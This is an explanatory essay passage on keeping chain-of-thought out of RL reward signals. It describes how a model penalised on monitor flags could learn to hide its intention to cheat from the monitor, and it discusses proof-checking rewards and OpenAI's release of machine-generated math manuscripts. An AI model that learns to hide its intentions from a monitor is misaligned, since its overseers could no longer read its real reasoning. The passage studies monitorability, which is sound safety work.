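The remaining objection is that rewarding a model for how its trace looks may teach it to write reasoning that scores well, making the trace a worse record of how the model reached its answer. Under OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, automated graders should not have access to the model's step-by-step reasoning during reinforcement learning, The Indian Express reports. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, gives the relevant heading as "Prevent training on chain-of-thought".

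The guidelines come from OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before they continue it. A safety case is a structured argument about risk, backed by evidence, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called the guidelines early and said it expected to revise them. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, says that the company has since introduced safety cases.

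OpenAI still wants monitors to read the traces. It pointed out in its November post that a model is easier to monitor when its trace includes its intention to cheat. A monitor can alert a person or pause a run without changing the model's reward. But if developers lowered the reward for every rollout the monitor flagged, the monitor would become a grader, and the model could learn to leave out whatever triggered the flag.

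A trainer can still grade a proof that the model submits as its answer. A student's rough notes help a teacher see how the student thinks, while the proof handed in has to convince a reader. If a model shapes its proof to satisfy a checker that accepts only valid proofs, the reader gets a valid proof. The private reasoning will still change, because the update applies to the whole rollout, including the part the grader never saw. But two rollouts with the same proof will get the same reward, however different their private reasoning.

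Many of the small models in the training experiments wrote a single text that served as both notes and solution. Someone who wants to follow OpenAI's guideline with such a model would first have to separate the notes from the solution.

In OpenAI's mathematical work, the submitted answer is its own justification. In October 2026, the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they fall into 372 families of related results, that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that each result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average. The release also includes Lean versions of many of the proofs, and separate summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the families.

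For an open problem, a bare claim that the conjecture is true would be worth little because there is no answer key, so mathematicians need the proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) had made a similar point in February about the company's attempts at ten research-level problems. Unlike short-answer mathematics, these problems required complete arguments, which were hard to verify without expert review.

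A reward for a valid proof is an outcome reward in one sense, since it depends only on what the model submits. But a false step makes the proof invalid even if the theorem is true, so the model can't earn the reward with a correct conclusion alone. The model could find a valid proof by luck, but the proof would still justify the theorem.

This works only if someone or something checks the proof properly. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results had a formal version. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others, in some cases to repair the argument. The company had warned that results without a formal version might contain errors. A theorem with a faulty proof may still be true, and it can pass for an established result until someone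 finds the error.

A formal proof can also be correct without anyone understanding why the theorem holds. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that the advisory group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted thinks machine-produced arguments don't remove the need for human understanding and collective verification. The group also wants people to remain responsible for what they publish. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes an earlier, smaller release for which the company took responsibility for the correctness of the manuscripts and the Lean proofs, although the model had produced the mathematical arguments.
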